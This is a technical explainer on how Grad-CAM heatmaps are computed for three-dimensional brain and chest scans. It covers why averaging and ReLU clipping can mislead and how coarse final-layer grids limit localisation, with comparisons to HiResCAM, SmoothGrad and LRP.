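# Grad-CAM on three-dimensional medical images: how well it localises, and why it can fail

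## How Grad-CAM makes a heatmap from a brain scan

Grad-CAM (Gradient-weighted Class Activation Mapping) is a method for explaining the output of a convolutional neural network, a kind of machine-learning model that recognises patterns in images. For one image and one output of the network, it produces a heatmap, which is a grid of scores, one for each location, usually shown in colour over the image. High scores should mark the parts of the image that mattered for that output. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) presented the method for photographs. Medical researchers have since applied it to brain scans, where a network may predict a diagnosis, a person's age or how long a patient with a tumour will live. These heatmaps are harder to check than those for photographs, because anyone can see whether a highlighted area covers the cat in a photograph, but nobody can tell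 just by looking at a brain scan which parts the network used to predict age.

### What the network does with a scan

A magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scanner produces a volume, a three-dimensional grid of voxels, rather than the flat grid of pixels in a photograph. Each voxel holds one number for the signal strength from a small block of tissue. In *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging*, Siegel, Cole and colleagues (2025) tested several heatmap methods on the brain scans of about 45,000 people, with voxels of 1 cubic millimetre. A volume in their standard frame measures 182 × 218 × 182 voxels, or about 7.2 million numbers. The colour photographs they used for comparison measure 224 × 224 pixels and contain about 150,000 numbers each.

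Before training, software strips the skull from each image and aligns the brain with a template, a reference brain with fixed coordinates. Siegel and colleagues used the MNI152 template and linear registration, which shifts, rotates, scales and shears the whole brain. Large structures then sit at roughly the same coordinates in everyone, but the folds of the cortex still don't match from person to person. To score heatmaps against an atlas of brain regions, Siegel and colleagues first warped the atlas outlines back to fit each participant. *Interpreting deep learning models for glioma survival classification* (Osadebey, Liu and colleagues, 2023) used scans from patients with glioma, a type of brain tumour. Each patient had four kinds of MRI, aligned to a different template, SRI24, in volumes of 240 × 240 × 155 voxels.

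The glioma network is small, with three blocks that each begin with a convolutional layer. This layer contains a set of filters, which are small cubes of weights learned during training. Each filter moves through the volume, and at every position the network multiplies the weights by the values they cover and adds up the products. This produces a feature map, a three-dimensional grid with high values where the local pattern resembles the one in the filter. The three blocks have 6, 16 and 32 filters, and each filter produces one feature map. In each block, a ReLU (rectified linear unit) then sets negative values to zero, and a max-pooling layer shrinks each map by keeping only the largest value in each small neighbourhood.

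From the second block on, the filters work on the previous block's feature maps instead of the scan. A single cell in a late feature map therefore depends on a large region of the scan, called its receptive field. Deeper layers can detect more abstract patterns but locate them less precisely. An early filter might respond to any edge between grey and white matter, while a late one might respond to a whole arrangement of tissue, but on a much coarser grid. The final convolutional layer is the last layer that still has a spatial grid. The network in the study by Siegel and colleagues, a three-dimensional version of the widely used ResNet-50, has the same basic structure with far more layers.

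From that point the network has to get down to one number, or a handful. Osadebey and colleagues used a fully connected layer, which gives every cell of every feature map its own weight. Many other networks use global average pooling, which replaces each feature map by its mean:

$$F^k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\sum_{l} A^k_{ijl}$$

Here $A^k_{ijl}$ is the value of feature map $k$ at cell $(i, j, l)$, $Z$ is the number of cells in the map, and $F^k$ is the mean. Thirty-two maps become thirty-two numbers, and a linear layer computes a weighted sum of them. Averaging discards position, so the linear layer receives how strongly each pattern occurs in the scan but not where. For classification, a final softmax step converts the class scores into probabilities that add up to one. A network that predicts a quantity, such as age, outputs the weighted sum directly.

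### Faithful heatmaps and plausible ones

Suppose a network predicts the volume of the hippocampus, a small structure deep in the brain that matters for memory. The sizes of brain structures vary together with head size and age, and Siegel and colleagues point out that a network can therefore do well on this task by using the size of the ventricles, the large fluid-filled cavities that stand out on any scan, instead of measuring the hippocampus. If it does, an accurate heatmap will mark the ventricles, even though a neurologist would expect it to mark the hippocampus.

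The ventricle heatmap is faithful, but the hippocampus heatmap is merely plausible. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model did, and plausibility is how convincing people find it. Both terms were already in use when Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, urged researchers to stop confusing them. They wrote about language software, but the distinction does not depend on language. They argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by inspection, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. Human ratings therefore measure plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg consider a plausible but unfaithful explanation possibly the worst case, and give the example of a judge who relies on one when a model predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. A doctor who is reassured by a heatmap because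 it highlights the expected organ is in much the same position.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree. Any explanation simplifies the model, so a determined critic can always find an input where the explanation doesn't match what the model does. They think it is more useful to ask how faithful a method is for a given model and task. Bhati, Nahata and colleagues (2026) add, in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for 3D Medical Imaging*, a review of heatmaps for volumetric scans, that a faithful heatmap need not be clinically meaningful. A doctor learns nothing about the hippocampus from the ventricle heatmap, but can see what the model is doing, which is worth knowing before anyone relies on the model.

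### The calculation in three dimensions

Grad-CAM takes a trained network, one scan and one output to explain. The calculation starts at the final convolutional layer, which has $K$ feature maps. Each map is $d'$ cells deep, $h'$ high and $w'$ wide, for a total of $Z = d'h'w'$ cells.

The user first chooses an output score, $y^c$. In a classifier, this is the score for some class $c$. Selvaraju and colleagues take it before the softmax, whereas Osadebey and colleagues, who classified survival as short, medium or long, took it from the softmax layer. A softmax probability also rises when the scores of the other classes fall, so a heatmap made from it mixes evidence for one class with evidence against the others. A network that predicts a quantity has only one output, and Rahman, Calhoun and Plis (2026), in *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging*, note that one can use it directly.

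Next comes the gradient of that score with respect to the feature maps. For each cell of each map, the partial derivative

$$\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ijl}}$$

gives the rate at which the score would change if the value in that one cell rose slightly while all the other cells stayed as they were. A positive derivative means that more of this pattern at this place would push the score up. Software obtains all the derivatives at once by backpropagation, the same procedure that training uses, and it can stop at the final convolutional layer without going all the way back to the scan. The result is a second set of grids, one grid of derivatives for each feature map and of the same shape.

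Grad-CAM then averages each grid of derivatives over depth, height and width, which leaves a single weight per feature map:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{d'h'w'}\sum_{i=1}^{d'}\sum_{j=1}^{h'}\sum_{l=1}^{w'}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ijl}}$$

The weight $\alpha_k^c$ stands for the importance of feature map $k$ to the score $y^c$. This is the formula for photographs with a third sum added. (In the version that Osadebey and colleagues print, the letter $k$ serves both for the feature map and for the third spatial axis, which can confuse a reader who tries to program it.)

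The next step multiplies each feature map by its weight, adds the maps together cell by cell, and sets every negative total to zero:

$$L^c_{ijl} = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_{k=1}^{K}\alpha_k^c\,A^k_{ijl}\right), \qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$$

$L^c$ is the heatmap, still on the small grid of the final layer. Its spatial information comes only from the feature maps, because averaging leaves the weights with none.

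In a toy example, two feature maps with four cells each hold the values (4, 2, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 3, 0). The derivatives are (0.6, 0.4, 0.5, 0.5) for the first map and (−0.3, −0.1, −0.2, −0.2) for the second. Each map's weight is the mean of its derivatives, which gives 0.5 and −0.2. The weighted sum of the maps is (2.0, 0.8, −0.6, 0), and the ReLU turns this into (2.0, 0.8, 0, 0). The heatmap is therefore brightest in the first cell. It shows the third and fourth cells as identical, even though the second map was strong in the third cell and counted against the score there, while both maps were zero in the fourth.

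The last step enlarges the small grid to the size of the scan. For photographs, Selvaraju and colleagues used bilinear interpolation, which fills in the values between neighbouring cells along two axes. A volume needs trilinear interpolation, which does the same along three. Interpolation makes the heatmap smooth but adds no detail. The formula that Bhati and colleagues give enlarges the grid before applying the ReLU. This order slightly changes the borders of a bright area. Between a cell with value 1 and a neighbour with value −1, the brightness reaches zero halfway if the grid is enlarged first, but fades over the whole distance if the ReLU is applied first.

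Researchers often process the heatmap further before examining it. Osadebey and colleagues averaged the heatmaps within each survival class, matched the slices of the average to those of the SRI24 template, and then erased everything outside the brain's outline. A published brain heatmap may therefore be an edited group average rather than an explanation of any single prediction.

### CAM, and where the averaging comes from

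Averaging the derivatives may look arbitrary. It comes from an older method, class activation mapping or CAM, which Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, devised for networks that end in global average pooling and one linear layer. In such a network the score is a weighted sum of means, and one can swap the order of the sums:

$$y^c = \sum_k w_k^c\,\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j,l}A^k_{ijl} = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j,l}\Bigl(\sum_k w_k^c\,A^k_{ijl}\Bigr)$$

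where $w_k^c$ is the weight that the linear layer gives to feature map $k$ for class $c$. The expression in large brackets is the CAM heatmap. Apart from a constant term in the linear layer, which Zhou and colleagues set to zero, the cells of this heatmap average exactly to the score. So CAM is a piece of bookkeeping more than an estimate, at least as far back as the final convolutional layer. It cannot account for what the earlier layers did with the scan.

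CAM works only for this one design. Zhou and colleagues had to take existing networks, remove their fully connected layers and retrain the networks, which in most cases lowered classification accuracy by 1 to 2 percentage points. Grad-CAM requires neither step. In a network of the CAM type, the derivative of the score is $w_k^c/Z$ in every cell of map $k$, so the average is also $w_k^c/Z$, and Grad-CAM gives the CAM heatmap up to a constant factor and the clipping of negative values. Residual networks such as ResNet-50 normally have this design. Where fully connected layers follow the feature maps, the derivatives differ from cell to cell, and their average is an approximation that can be wrong.

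### Why the final layer, and what worked on photographs

The formulas don't require the final convolutional layer. Selvaraju and colleagues chose it because deeper layers respond to more meaningful features, such as parts of objects, and it is the deepest layer that still has a grid. The fully connected layers after it don't preserve position. They supported the choice with examples. In a photograph of a cat, heatmaps from shallower layers located the animal progressively worse. The ReLU removes negative values, which in a photograph probably belong to another object. When Selvaraju and colleagues left it out, the error in locating objects rose from 59.65% to 74.98%. The arguments for the final convolutional layer and the ReLU both depend on the image containing distinct objects made up of recognisable parts.

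Grad-CAM did well on photographs compared with other heatmap methods. The main test used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and required the name of the object and a box around it. Selvaraju and colleagues kept the part of each heatmap above 15% of its maximum and drew the box around the largest connected patch. With VGG-16, a standard network of the time, the top guess had the wrong name or box in 56.51% of the photographs for Grad-CAM, against 57.20% for CAM and 61.12% for a heatmap made from plain gradients. These errors include the 30.38% of photographs that the network named incorrectly. Among those it named correctly, Grad-CAM's box was right in about five out of eight. When the network was allowed five guesses, CAM did slightly better, with 45.14% errors against 46.41% for Grad-CAM.

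In another test, a heatmap counts as correct if its brightest point lands on the named object, or if it stays dim when that object is absent. Grad-CAM scored 70.58% and a competing method 60.30%. Selvaraju and colleagues also showed heatmaps to 43 online workers and asked which of two objects each one depicted. Some of the heatmaps came from Guided Grad-CAM, a sharper variant that multiplies the Grad-CAM map by a fine-grained gradient map. The workers chose correctly in 61.23% of cases with Guided Grad-CAM and in 44.44% with the fine-grained map alone.

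All of these tests score a heatmap by how well it matches where a person would point. By Jacovi and Goldberg's standard they measure plausibility, because the right answers come from human labels. Selvaraju and colleagues ran a separate test for faithfulness. They covered one patch of a photograph after another, recorded how far the score fell each time, and compared the result with the heatmap. Over 2,510 photographs, the rank correlation was 0.254 for Grad-CAM, 0.208 for CAM and 0.168 for Guided Backpropagation, the fine-grained map from the study with online workers. This supports the claim that Grad-CAM is more faithful than the other two methods, but little more, because 0.254 is a weak correlation on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement.

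Selvaraju and colleagues' most persuasive example is a small one, in which they trained a network to tell doctors from nurses using pictures from an image search. It did worse than expected on new pictures, and the heatmaps highlighted faces and hair. In the training pictures, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women, so the network had apparently learned to sort people by sex. After they added female doctors and male nurses to the training set, accuracy on a balanced test set rose from 82% to 90%. In the ventricle case, the heatmap also marked something it should not have, but without the same good outcome. The problem was easier to spot here because faces are large and familiar.

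### Two methods that work at the level of the voxel

Two other methods are compared with Grad-CAM on brain scans. Both work back to the input, so they give each voxel its own score without enlarging a small grid.

SmoothGrad, from Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, begins with the gradient of the output score with respect to the image itself, $M_c(x) = \partial y^c/\partial x$, where $x$ is the image. This map tends to look speckled. Smilkov and colleagues suspect that the derivatives jump about over changes in the image too small for anyone to notice, and their remedy is to add random noise to the image several times and average the maps:

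$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{m=1}^{n}M_c(x+\varepsilon_m), \qquad \varepsilon_m \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2)$$

Here $n$ is the number of noisy copies, $\varepsilon_m$ the noise in copy $m$, and $\sigma$ its standard deviation. They found that noise of 10 to 20% of the image's range of values worked well and that using more than 50 copies changed little, but they judged this by eye because they had no known answers to compare against. Siegel and colleagues used a noise level of 0.1 and 20 copies. Rahman and colleagues caution that the method has no theoretical guarantee and shares the weaknesses of the gradient, which can be close to zero for a very important feature once the network's response to it has levelled off.

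Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, does not measure sensitivity to small changes. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, treat the output score as a quantity to share out among the units of the layer before, then among the units of the layer before that, and so on back to the pixels or voxels. In the basic rule each unit receives a share in proportion to what it contributed:

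$$R_{i\leftarrow k} = R_k\,\frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}}$$

where $R_k$ is the relevance of unit $k$, $a_i$ the activation of unit $i$ in the layer before, $w_{ik}$ the weight of the connection between them, and $h$ runs over all the units that feed into $k$. The total stays the same from layer to layer. Positive relevance at a voxel counts as evidence for the output and negative relevance as evidence against it. Bach and colleagues define LRP by such constraints and not by one fixed recipe, so many versions exist. They can give different heatmaps for the same prediction, and Siegel and colleagues tested four common sets of rules.

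Grad-CAM is simpler than both and needs less computation, and its smooth patches are pleasant to look at. But it nearly always produces a patch. Unless every total in the small grid is zero or negative, some cell has the highest value, and display software normally stretches the colour scale so that this cell appears at full brightness, however weak the evidence behind it. We would hope to see a bright area over the hippocampus if the model measures the hippocampus, but the arithmetic could also produce one if it doesn't, so the bright area alone doesn't show which tissue the model used.

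## How averaging and clipping can mark the wrong place

Grad-CAM can highlight tissue that the network ignored, or even tissue that lowered the output. Both the averaging of the derivatives and the ReLU that removes negative totals can cause this. In *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, Draelos and Carin (2020) worked out how the averaging causes the error.

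### One weight for a whole feature map

Grad-CAM multiplies every cell of a feature map by the same weight, so it can reverse the sign of the whole map but cannot change the sign or importance of one cell relative to the others. The network itself can treat the same feature differently in different places. For example, a fully connected layer has a separate weight for each cell, so light grey tissue can count towards a diagnosis in one part of the scan and against it in another.

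A feature map with four cells might have the values (3, 1, 0, 2), and the derivatives of the score with respect to those values might be (−1, 1, 1, 3). Grad-CAM multiplies the map by the mean derivative, which is 1, so the heatmap is the same as the feature map and peaks in the first cell. But the derivative in that cell is negative, so the pattern there lowers the score. Draelos and Carin's alternative, HiResCAM, multiplies each value by its own derivative, which gives (−3, 1, 0, 6), with the peak in the fourth cell.

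If a single linear layer without a constant term produced the score, the score is −3 + 1 + 0 + 6 = 4. Grad-CAM is brightest at the first cell, even though the pattern there lowers the score. Erasing the pattern from that cell would raise the score to 7, while erasing it from the fourth would reduce the score to −2.

With many feature maps, HiResCAM adds up these products at each cell:

$$H^c_{ijl} = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ijl}}\,A^k_{ijl}$$

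The remaining steps, the ReLU and the enlargement to the size of the scan, are the same as in Grad-CAM.

The HiResCAM values in the example add up to the score of 4, while the Grad-CAM values add up to 6. *Respond-CAM* (2018), a paper on networks for three-dimensional images, had already proposed that a heatmap's values should sum to the score, and its experiments showed that Grad-CAM hardly met this condition. A little algebra gives the size of the error for one feature map. Writing $g^k_{ijl}$ for the derivative in a cell,

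$$\sum_{i,j,l} g^k_{ijl}A^k_{ijl} \;-\; \alpha_k^c\sum_{i,j,l}A^k_{ijl} \;=\; Z\,\mathrm{Cov}(g^k, A^k)$$

where the covariance runs over the $Z$ cells of the map. The total comes out right if the derivatives and the activations are uncorrelated across the map. It comes out too high if the network gives a pattern less weight in the places where the pattern is strong, as in the example, where the covariance is −0.5 and the error is −2. Single cells can still be wrong when the total is right.

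### What HiResCAM guarantees

HiResCAM comes with a proof of faithfulness, under two conditions. The user must compute it at the final convolutional layer, and exactly one fully connected layer must follow. The score is then

$$y^c = b^c + \sum_{k}\sum_{i,j,l} w^{k,c}_{ijl}\,A^k_{ijl}$$

with a constant $b^c$ and one weight $w^{k,c}_{ijl}$ for each cell of each map. The derivative with respect to a cell is simply its weight, so HiResCAM displays the terms that the network itself added together to get the score. Grad-CAM replaces all the weights for one map by their mean, a number that appears nowhere in the network's calculation.

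With several fully connected layers, the derivatives only describe how the score responds to small changes around the current scan, and Draelos and Carin claim no guarantee for either method. There is a case for averaging in such networks, because derivatives in deep networks can be noisy or close to zero, while the feature maps reliably keep the layout of the image, as Cai (2025) points out in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*. Averaging then gives up some accuracy about each cell's contribution for a steadier picture. This argument doesn't apply when a single linear layer follows the maps, because the derivatives are then the network's exact weights and contain no noise.

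Draelos and Carin compared Grad-CAM and HiResCAM on 1,449 photographs from the PASCAL VOC collection, measuring how far each heatmap was from the true contributions of the cells. Grad-CAM's distance was above zero for all 20 kinds of object. HiResCAM's was zero, as it had to be, because HiResCAM provably equals the true contributions in the networks they used. The comparison therefore shows that the two methods differ in practice, but it isn't a separate test of HiResCAM.

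Grad-CAM matched the object outlines slightly better than HiResCAM. Its average overlap was 31.8% in one network and 29.4% in the other, compared with 29.1% and 28.9% for HiResCAM. Online workers who saw 250 pairs of heatmaps also found Grad-CAM's highlights bigger, rounder and more focused on the object for most kinds of object. Draelos and Carin argue that overlap is the wrong measure for an explanation, because a faithful heatmap scores lower whenever the network uses something outside the object, such as the tracks under a train. Their step-by-step analysis of one image suggests that averaging exaggerates the strongest feature maps, which in that case covered more of the object. So averaging can make a heatmap look more plausible while making it less faithful to what the network used.

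### Heatmaps that marked the wrong organ

The error is more serious in medical scans because a neighbouring patch may be a different organ. Draelos and Carin (2021) used 36,316 computed tomography (CT) scans, which are three-dimensional images built from X-ray measurements, in *Explainable multiple abnormality classification of chest CT volumes*. Each scan had labels for the abnormalities it contained, but no outlines showing where they were.

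AxialNet passes a scan through a two-dimensional convolutional network three neighbouring horizontal slices at a time. One fully connected layer then turns each group's feature maps into a score for each of 80 abnormalities, and the scan's score for each abnormality is the average over all 135 groups. Averaging only divides every weight by 135, so HiResCAM's guarantee still holds. The design also limits the vertical position of the evidence quite tightly, because a feature-map cell's receptive field cannot reach beyond its own three slices.

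For some abnormalities, such as honeycombing, a scarring pattern, both methods gave reasonable heatmaps. For others, they highlighted different organs. When the network correctly predicted ground-glass opacity, a haze in the lung, HiResCAM marked the lungs, while Grad-CAM made it look as if the network had relied on tissue outside them. Draelos and Carin suspect that the network has feature maps that respond to light grey. The haze is light grey against dark lung, but the heart is lighter still, so a single positive weight for the whole map highlights the heart. This would be the same effect as in the four-cell example, but in a real chest scan. They didn't test this explanation by examining individual feature maps, though the mismatch itself follows from the proof.

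To measure this, they calculated the share of the highlighted area that lay in organs where the abnormality can occur, which they call OrganIoU. Drawing these regions by hand would have taken about 30 years, so they used software to combine locations mentioned in the radiologists' reports with automatic outlines of the lungs and the central chest, which holds the heart and great vessels.

They also changed the training. An added penalty, the mask loss, grows whenever a HiResCAM value outside the permitted organs is high:

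$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mask}} = -\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{forbidden}}\log(1-\tilde a_i)$$

Here $\tilde a_i$ is the heatmap value in cell $i$. Training minimised the usual classification error plus one third of this penalty. The scores on the test scans, in per cent, were:

| Training of AxialNet | Grad-CAM | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|
| Classification error only | 20.1 | 20.7 |
| With the mask loss added | 21.4 | 27.6 |

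The gain from the top left of the table to the bottom right is 37%. Changing the heatmap method on the original network raises the score by only 3%, from 20.1 to 20.7. Adding the mask loss, which changes the network rather than the way it is explained, raises the score by a further 33%, to 27.6.

Since HiResCAM shows the actual contributions in this network, the results in the right-hand column also mean that the mask loss moved the evidence towards the correct organs. Grad-CAM's score rose by only 1.3 points, so a researcher who relied on it would have concluded that the new training had barely worked. Even the improved network had more than 70% of its highlighted area in the wrong place.

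One fault HiResCAM exposed was a shortcut in predicting atherosclerosis, a disease of the arteries, in the great vessels. When the network was trained without the mask loss, its heatmap highlighted fat in the body wall. Being overweight raises the risk of the disease, but thin people get it too. For a thin patient with obvious calcium deposits in the vessel, this network gave a score 108% above its average. The network trained with the mask loss focused more on the vessel and gave the same patient a score 157% above average. This is a single case, but a heatmap should reveal this kind of problem.

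### Highlighting what a network cannot see

The only remaining objection to the evidence from the chest scans is that the proof may not capture what "used" means. In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) answered this objection by building networks that cannot use part of the image at all, so anything a heatmap marks there is wrong on any definition.

They began with a theorem about a very small network, with one convolutional layer, max pooling and one linear layer. They set the linear layer's weights for the lower half of the grid to zero and drew all the other weights at random. If the network has $V$ filters and $V$ is greater than 20, the expected Grad-CAM value in any cell, including the cells that the network cannot see, satisfies

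$$\mathbb{E}\left[L_{ij}\right] \;\ge\; C\,\frac{V-20}{\sqrt{V}}\,\lVert m\rVert_2$$

where $m$ is the patch of image under the cell, $\lVert m\rVert_2$ measures its brightness and $C$ is a positive constant. So on average Grad-CAM marks every place where the image isn't black.

The theorem applies only to an average over many untrained networks. With random weights, the total in an unseen cell is as likely to be negative as positive. The average is above zero only because the ReLU sets negative totals to zero, so in any one network some of the unseen cells will be dark.

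Their experiment used a trained, modified VGG-16. They removed its last max-pooling layer, so that the final grid had 14 × 14 cells, and permanently cut the connections from the bottom nine rows of that grid to the rest of the network. Cells in the remaining rows have large receptive fields that reach well down the image, so only the bottom 54 of the 224 rows of pixels, or 24% of the picture, had no route to the output. The network still classified 66.5% of photographs correctly with its top prediction, compared with 71.5% without the cut.

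Taimeskhanov and colleagues then made two sets of 100 pictures with one animal in the visible part and another of the same kind in the blind part. They spliced photographs together for one set and used an image generator for the other. They measured the size of the heatmap in the blind part as a percentage of its overall size, calculating each size as the square root of the sum of squares. Grad-CAM scored 22.7% on the spliced pictures and 21.6% on the generated ones. A uniform heatmap would score about 49%, so Grad-CAM favoured the visible part, but it still put considerable brightness on an animal that could not have affected the output. Six other methods that give each feature map a single weight also marked the blind part. HiResCAM scored 0% on both sets, because the derivative is zero in every cell without a connection to the output.

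HiResCAM made a different error, leaving its heatmap blank over the bottom 61% of the picture although only the bottom 24% was invisible to the network. Pixels in the rest of the blank area could still affect the output through cells higher up in the picture, whose receptive fields covered them. HiResCAM's guarantee applies to cells of the final layer, so a blank cell does not prove that the network ignored the voxels underneath it.

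### Where averaging makes no difference

All of these failures need a network that can weight the same feature map differently from place to place. Global average pooling removes that ability. Suppose the network replaces each feature map by its mean $F^k$ and then computes the score from these means in any way it likes, $y^c = f(F^1, \dots, F^K)$. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ijl}} = \frac{\partial f}{\partial F^k}\cdot\frac{\partial F^k}{\partial A^k_{ijl}} = \frac{1}{Z}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial F^k}$$

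The right-hand side doesn't contain $i$, $j$ or $l$, so the derivative is the same in every cell of the map. Averaging therefore leaves it unchanged, and Grad-CAM and HiResCAM give exactly the same heatmap. If $f$ is also linear, both match the CAM heatmap up to a constant factor. Draelos and Carin prove this agreement. For their experiments on photographs, they had to use variants of two standard networks without the pooling, because with it the Grad-CAM and HiResCAM heatmaps would have been identical.

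Their chest CT paper contains a check on this result. They trained AxialNet and several other networks on a smaller set of 2,000 scans. One of these networks, BodyCAM, ended in global average pooling and a linear layer, and its OrganIoU was 15.7 with both Grad-CAM and HiResCAM. AxialNet scored 18.7 with Grad-CAM and 21.5 with HiResCAM, and a version without some of its convolutional layers scored 10.0 with Grad-CAM and 19.7 with HiResCAM.

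Siegel and colleagues found that Grad-CAM failed to locate the right brain regions at the final layer of their three-dimensional ResNet-50 and at three earlier layers. If their network ended in pooling and one linear layer, as residual networks normally do, averaging cannot explain the failure at the final layer, and HiResCAM would have produced the same heatmaps there. Averaging could have contributed to the failures at the earlier layers, where the derivatives have passed back through further convolutions and ReLUs and differ from cell to cell. HiResCAM's proof doesn't cover those layers.

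The two methods agree when the feature maps are taken immediately before the pooling. A residual network has a ReLU between the last convolution and the pooling. If a program reads the maps before this ReLU, the derivatives are zero wherever the ReLU cut off a negative value, so the two methods can differ slightly even in a network of this design.

The glioma network has no such pooling, so its heatmaps can contain the averaging error. Readers of a published Grad-CAM heatmap can tell whether the error is possible by checking the network's final layers.

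### What the ReLU removes when the output is a quantity

Clipping can do damage whichever way the network ends. In a classifier the deleted evidence isn't lost, since the user can make another heatmap for another class. Cai derives a formula that makes this plain. For two classes, if $E_1$ and $E_2$ are the unclipped heatmaps for the raw scores and $p$ is the probability of the first class, then the unclipped heatmap for that probability is

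$$E = p(1-p)\,(E_1 - E_2)$$

For the second class the sign reverses. Whatever the ReLU deletes from one heatmap therefore appears in the other.

A network that predicts age or body mass index has one output and no competing class. A negative value in its heatmap marks tissue that lowers the prediction, which is as much a part of the result as tissue that raises it. *Brain Structural Saliency Over The Ages* (2022) reports that Hofmann and colleagues applied LRP to a simulated ageing task and found that high relevance indicated greater age and low relevance indicated lower age. A ReLU would have hidden the low relevance wherever it fell below zero.

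How much the ReLU hides depends on a constant in the network that is unrelated to the brain being scanned. In a network with global average pooling and a linear layer, the prediction equals this constant plus the average of the unclipped heatmap. Suppose the constant is 60 years and the network predicts an age of 48. The heatmap's cells must then average −12. The ReLU deletes most of the evidence that made this brain look young and leaves only the few places that made it look old. If another network made the same prediction with a constant of zero, its cells would average +48, and the ReLU might delete very little. Two networks that predict the same age for everyone can therefore produce quite different clipped heatmaps.

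In *Predicting Body Mass Index From Structural MRI Brain Images*, Vakli, Deák-Meszlényi and colleagues (2020) trained a network on 13,938 brain scans, and its predictions on 2,000 new ones were off by 2.48 kg/m² on average. They left out the ReLU to see features that influenced the prediction in either direction. But they then standardised each heatmap to a mean of zero before averaging over people. After that step, a positive value means that a place scored above the average for that person's scan, not that it raised the predicted body mass index. The published map therefore shows both positive and negative values but not the original zero point. Their network also has a hidden layer after the pooling, so Grad-CAM and HiResCAM agree in it but neither comes with a guarantee.

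Other researchers have handled negative values in other ways:

- *Weakly Supervised Object Detection with 2D and 3D Regression Neural Networks* (2019) gives the Grad-CAM formula without a ReLU.
- *Uncovering the Background-Induced bias in RGB based 6-DoF Object Pose Estimation* (2023), on estimating the position and orientation of objects, takes the absolute value of the weighted map. This keeps all strong evidence but no longer shows which way it pushed.
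- *Estimating brain age based on a healthy population with deep learning* (2019) highlights places where the gradient is small. A small gradient means that a slight change there would hardly alter the predicted age, so the colours carry a different meaning from those of ordinary Grad-CAM.
- *Age Sensitive Hippocampal Functional Connectivity* (2025) uses LayerCAM, a variant that sets negative derivatives to zero before multiplying them by the feature maps.

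LayerCAM removes negative contributions before summing the feature maps, which can create an error that a ReLU applied after the sum avoids. If one feature map contributes +2 at a cell and another contributes −5, the total is −3 and HiResCAM leaves the cell dark. LayerCAM drops the −5 and shows the cell as positive evidence with a value of 2. Cai therefore argues that any ReLU should come after the sum.

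These heatmaps may all carry the same label in a published figure, although they show different things. Vakli and colleagues did not compare their heatmaps with clipped ones, so their results don't measure how much clipping hurts, and the known figures come from photographs. In those tests, removing the ReLU made object localisation much worse, while taking the absolute value of each derivative lowered the error by about 1.5 percentage points. Selvaraju and colleagues add that most of the photographs contain only one kind of object, so the test could hardly penalise a heatmap for confusing evidence for and against. A reasonable hypothesis is that clipping lowers localisation scores for brain age or body mass index. One could test this by making both versions from the same network and scans and scoring them against a known region. If the hypothesis is right, the clipped version should do worst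 for people whose predicted value lies far below the network's constant.

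## How coarse the final layer is

A Grad-CAM heatmap can be no finer than the layer it comes from, no matter how well the weights are chosen or how negative values are handled. In a standard residual network, the final convolutional layer has six or seven cells along each side of the image. This is often enough to find an object in a photograph, but in a brain scan a single cell can cover a whole structure and most of its neighbours.

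### How strides and pooling shrink the grid

A filter with a stride of 1 moves through the volume one voxel at a time, so its feature map is about as large as its input. With a stride of 2, it skips every other position, which leaves half as many cells along each axis. Max pooling usually has a stride of 2 as well. After $P$ halvings, an axis of $D$ voxels has about $D/2^P$ cells.

ResNet-50 normally halves each side of the image five times, a 32-fold reduction, so a 224 × 224 photograph becomes a 7 × 7 grid. An object that fills a fifth of the photograph then covers about ten of the 49 cells, enough to show roughly where it is and whether it is tall or wide.

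The standard brain volume measures 182 × 218 × 182 voxels. Halving each side five times and rounding up gives a final grid of 6 × 7 × 6 cells, the same grid as in a published Alzheimer's disease study listed by Bhati and colleagues. Each cell covers 32 × 32 × 32 voxels, or about 33 cubic centimetres of tissue. A hippocampus measures 3 to 4 cubic centimetres, so it would fill about a tenth of one cell.

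The brain grid has five times as many cells as the photograph's, but each cell covers 32,768 voxels, compared with 1,024 pixels in the photograph, because the third dimension adds another factor of 32. The hippocampus is about 4 centimetres long, which is longer than a cell, so it will usually cross a border and share each cell with other tissue, including the lower horn of the lateral ventricle, which runs alongside it. A heatmap this coarse may therefore be unable to show whether a network used the hippocampus or relied on the ventricles as a shortcut.

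Some networks shrink one axis less than the others. *Learning Spatio-Temporal Features with 3D Residual Networks for Action Recognition* (2017) describes an early three-dimensional residual network for video clips of 16 frames. The network halves the picture five times, but 16 frames can be halved only four times, so its first layer has a stride of 2 across the picture and 1 through time. Siegel and colleagues used public code for networks of this kind. If they kept the video strides, their final grid had 12 × 7 × 6 cells of about 16 cubic centimetres each, and a hippocampus would fill about a fifth of a cell.

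Networks that work on single slices have a milder version of the problem. The network in *A Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support Framework for Brain Tumor MRI Classification* (Gupta and Monga, 2026) reduces a 299 × 299 image to 35 × 35, then 17 × 17, then 8 × 8 cells. Each final cell is about 37 pixels wide, and Gupta and Monga acknowledge that this limits how precisely the heatmap can locate a tumour.

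### Small lesions in large cells

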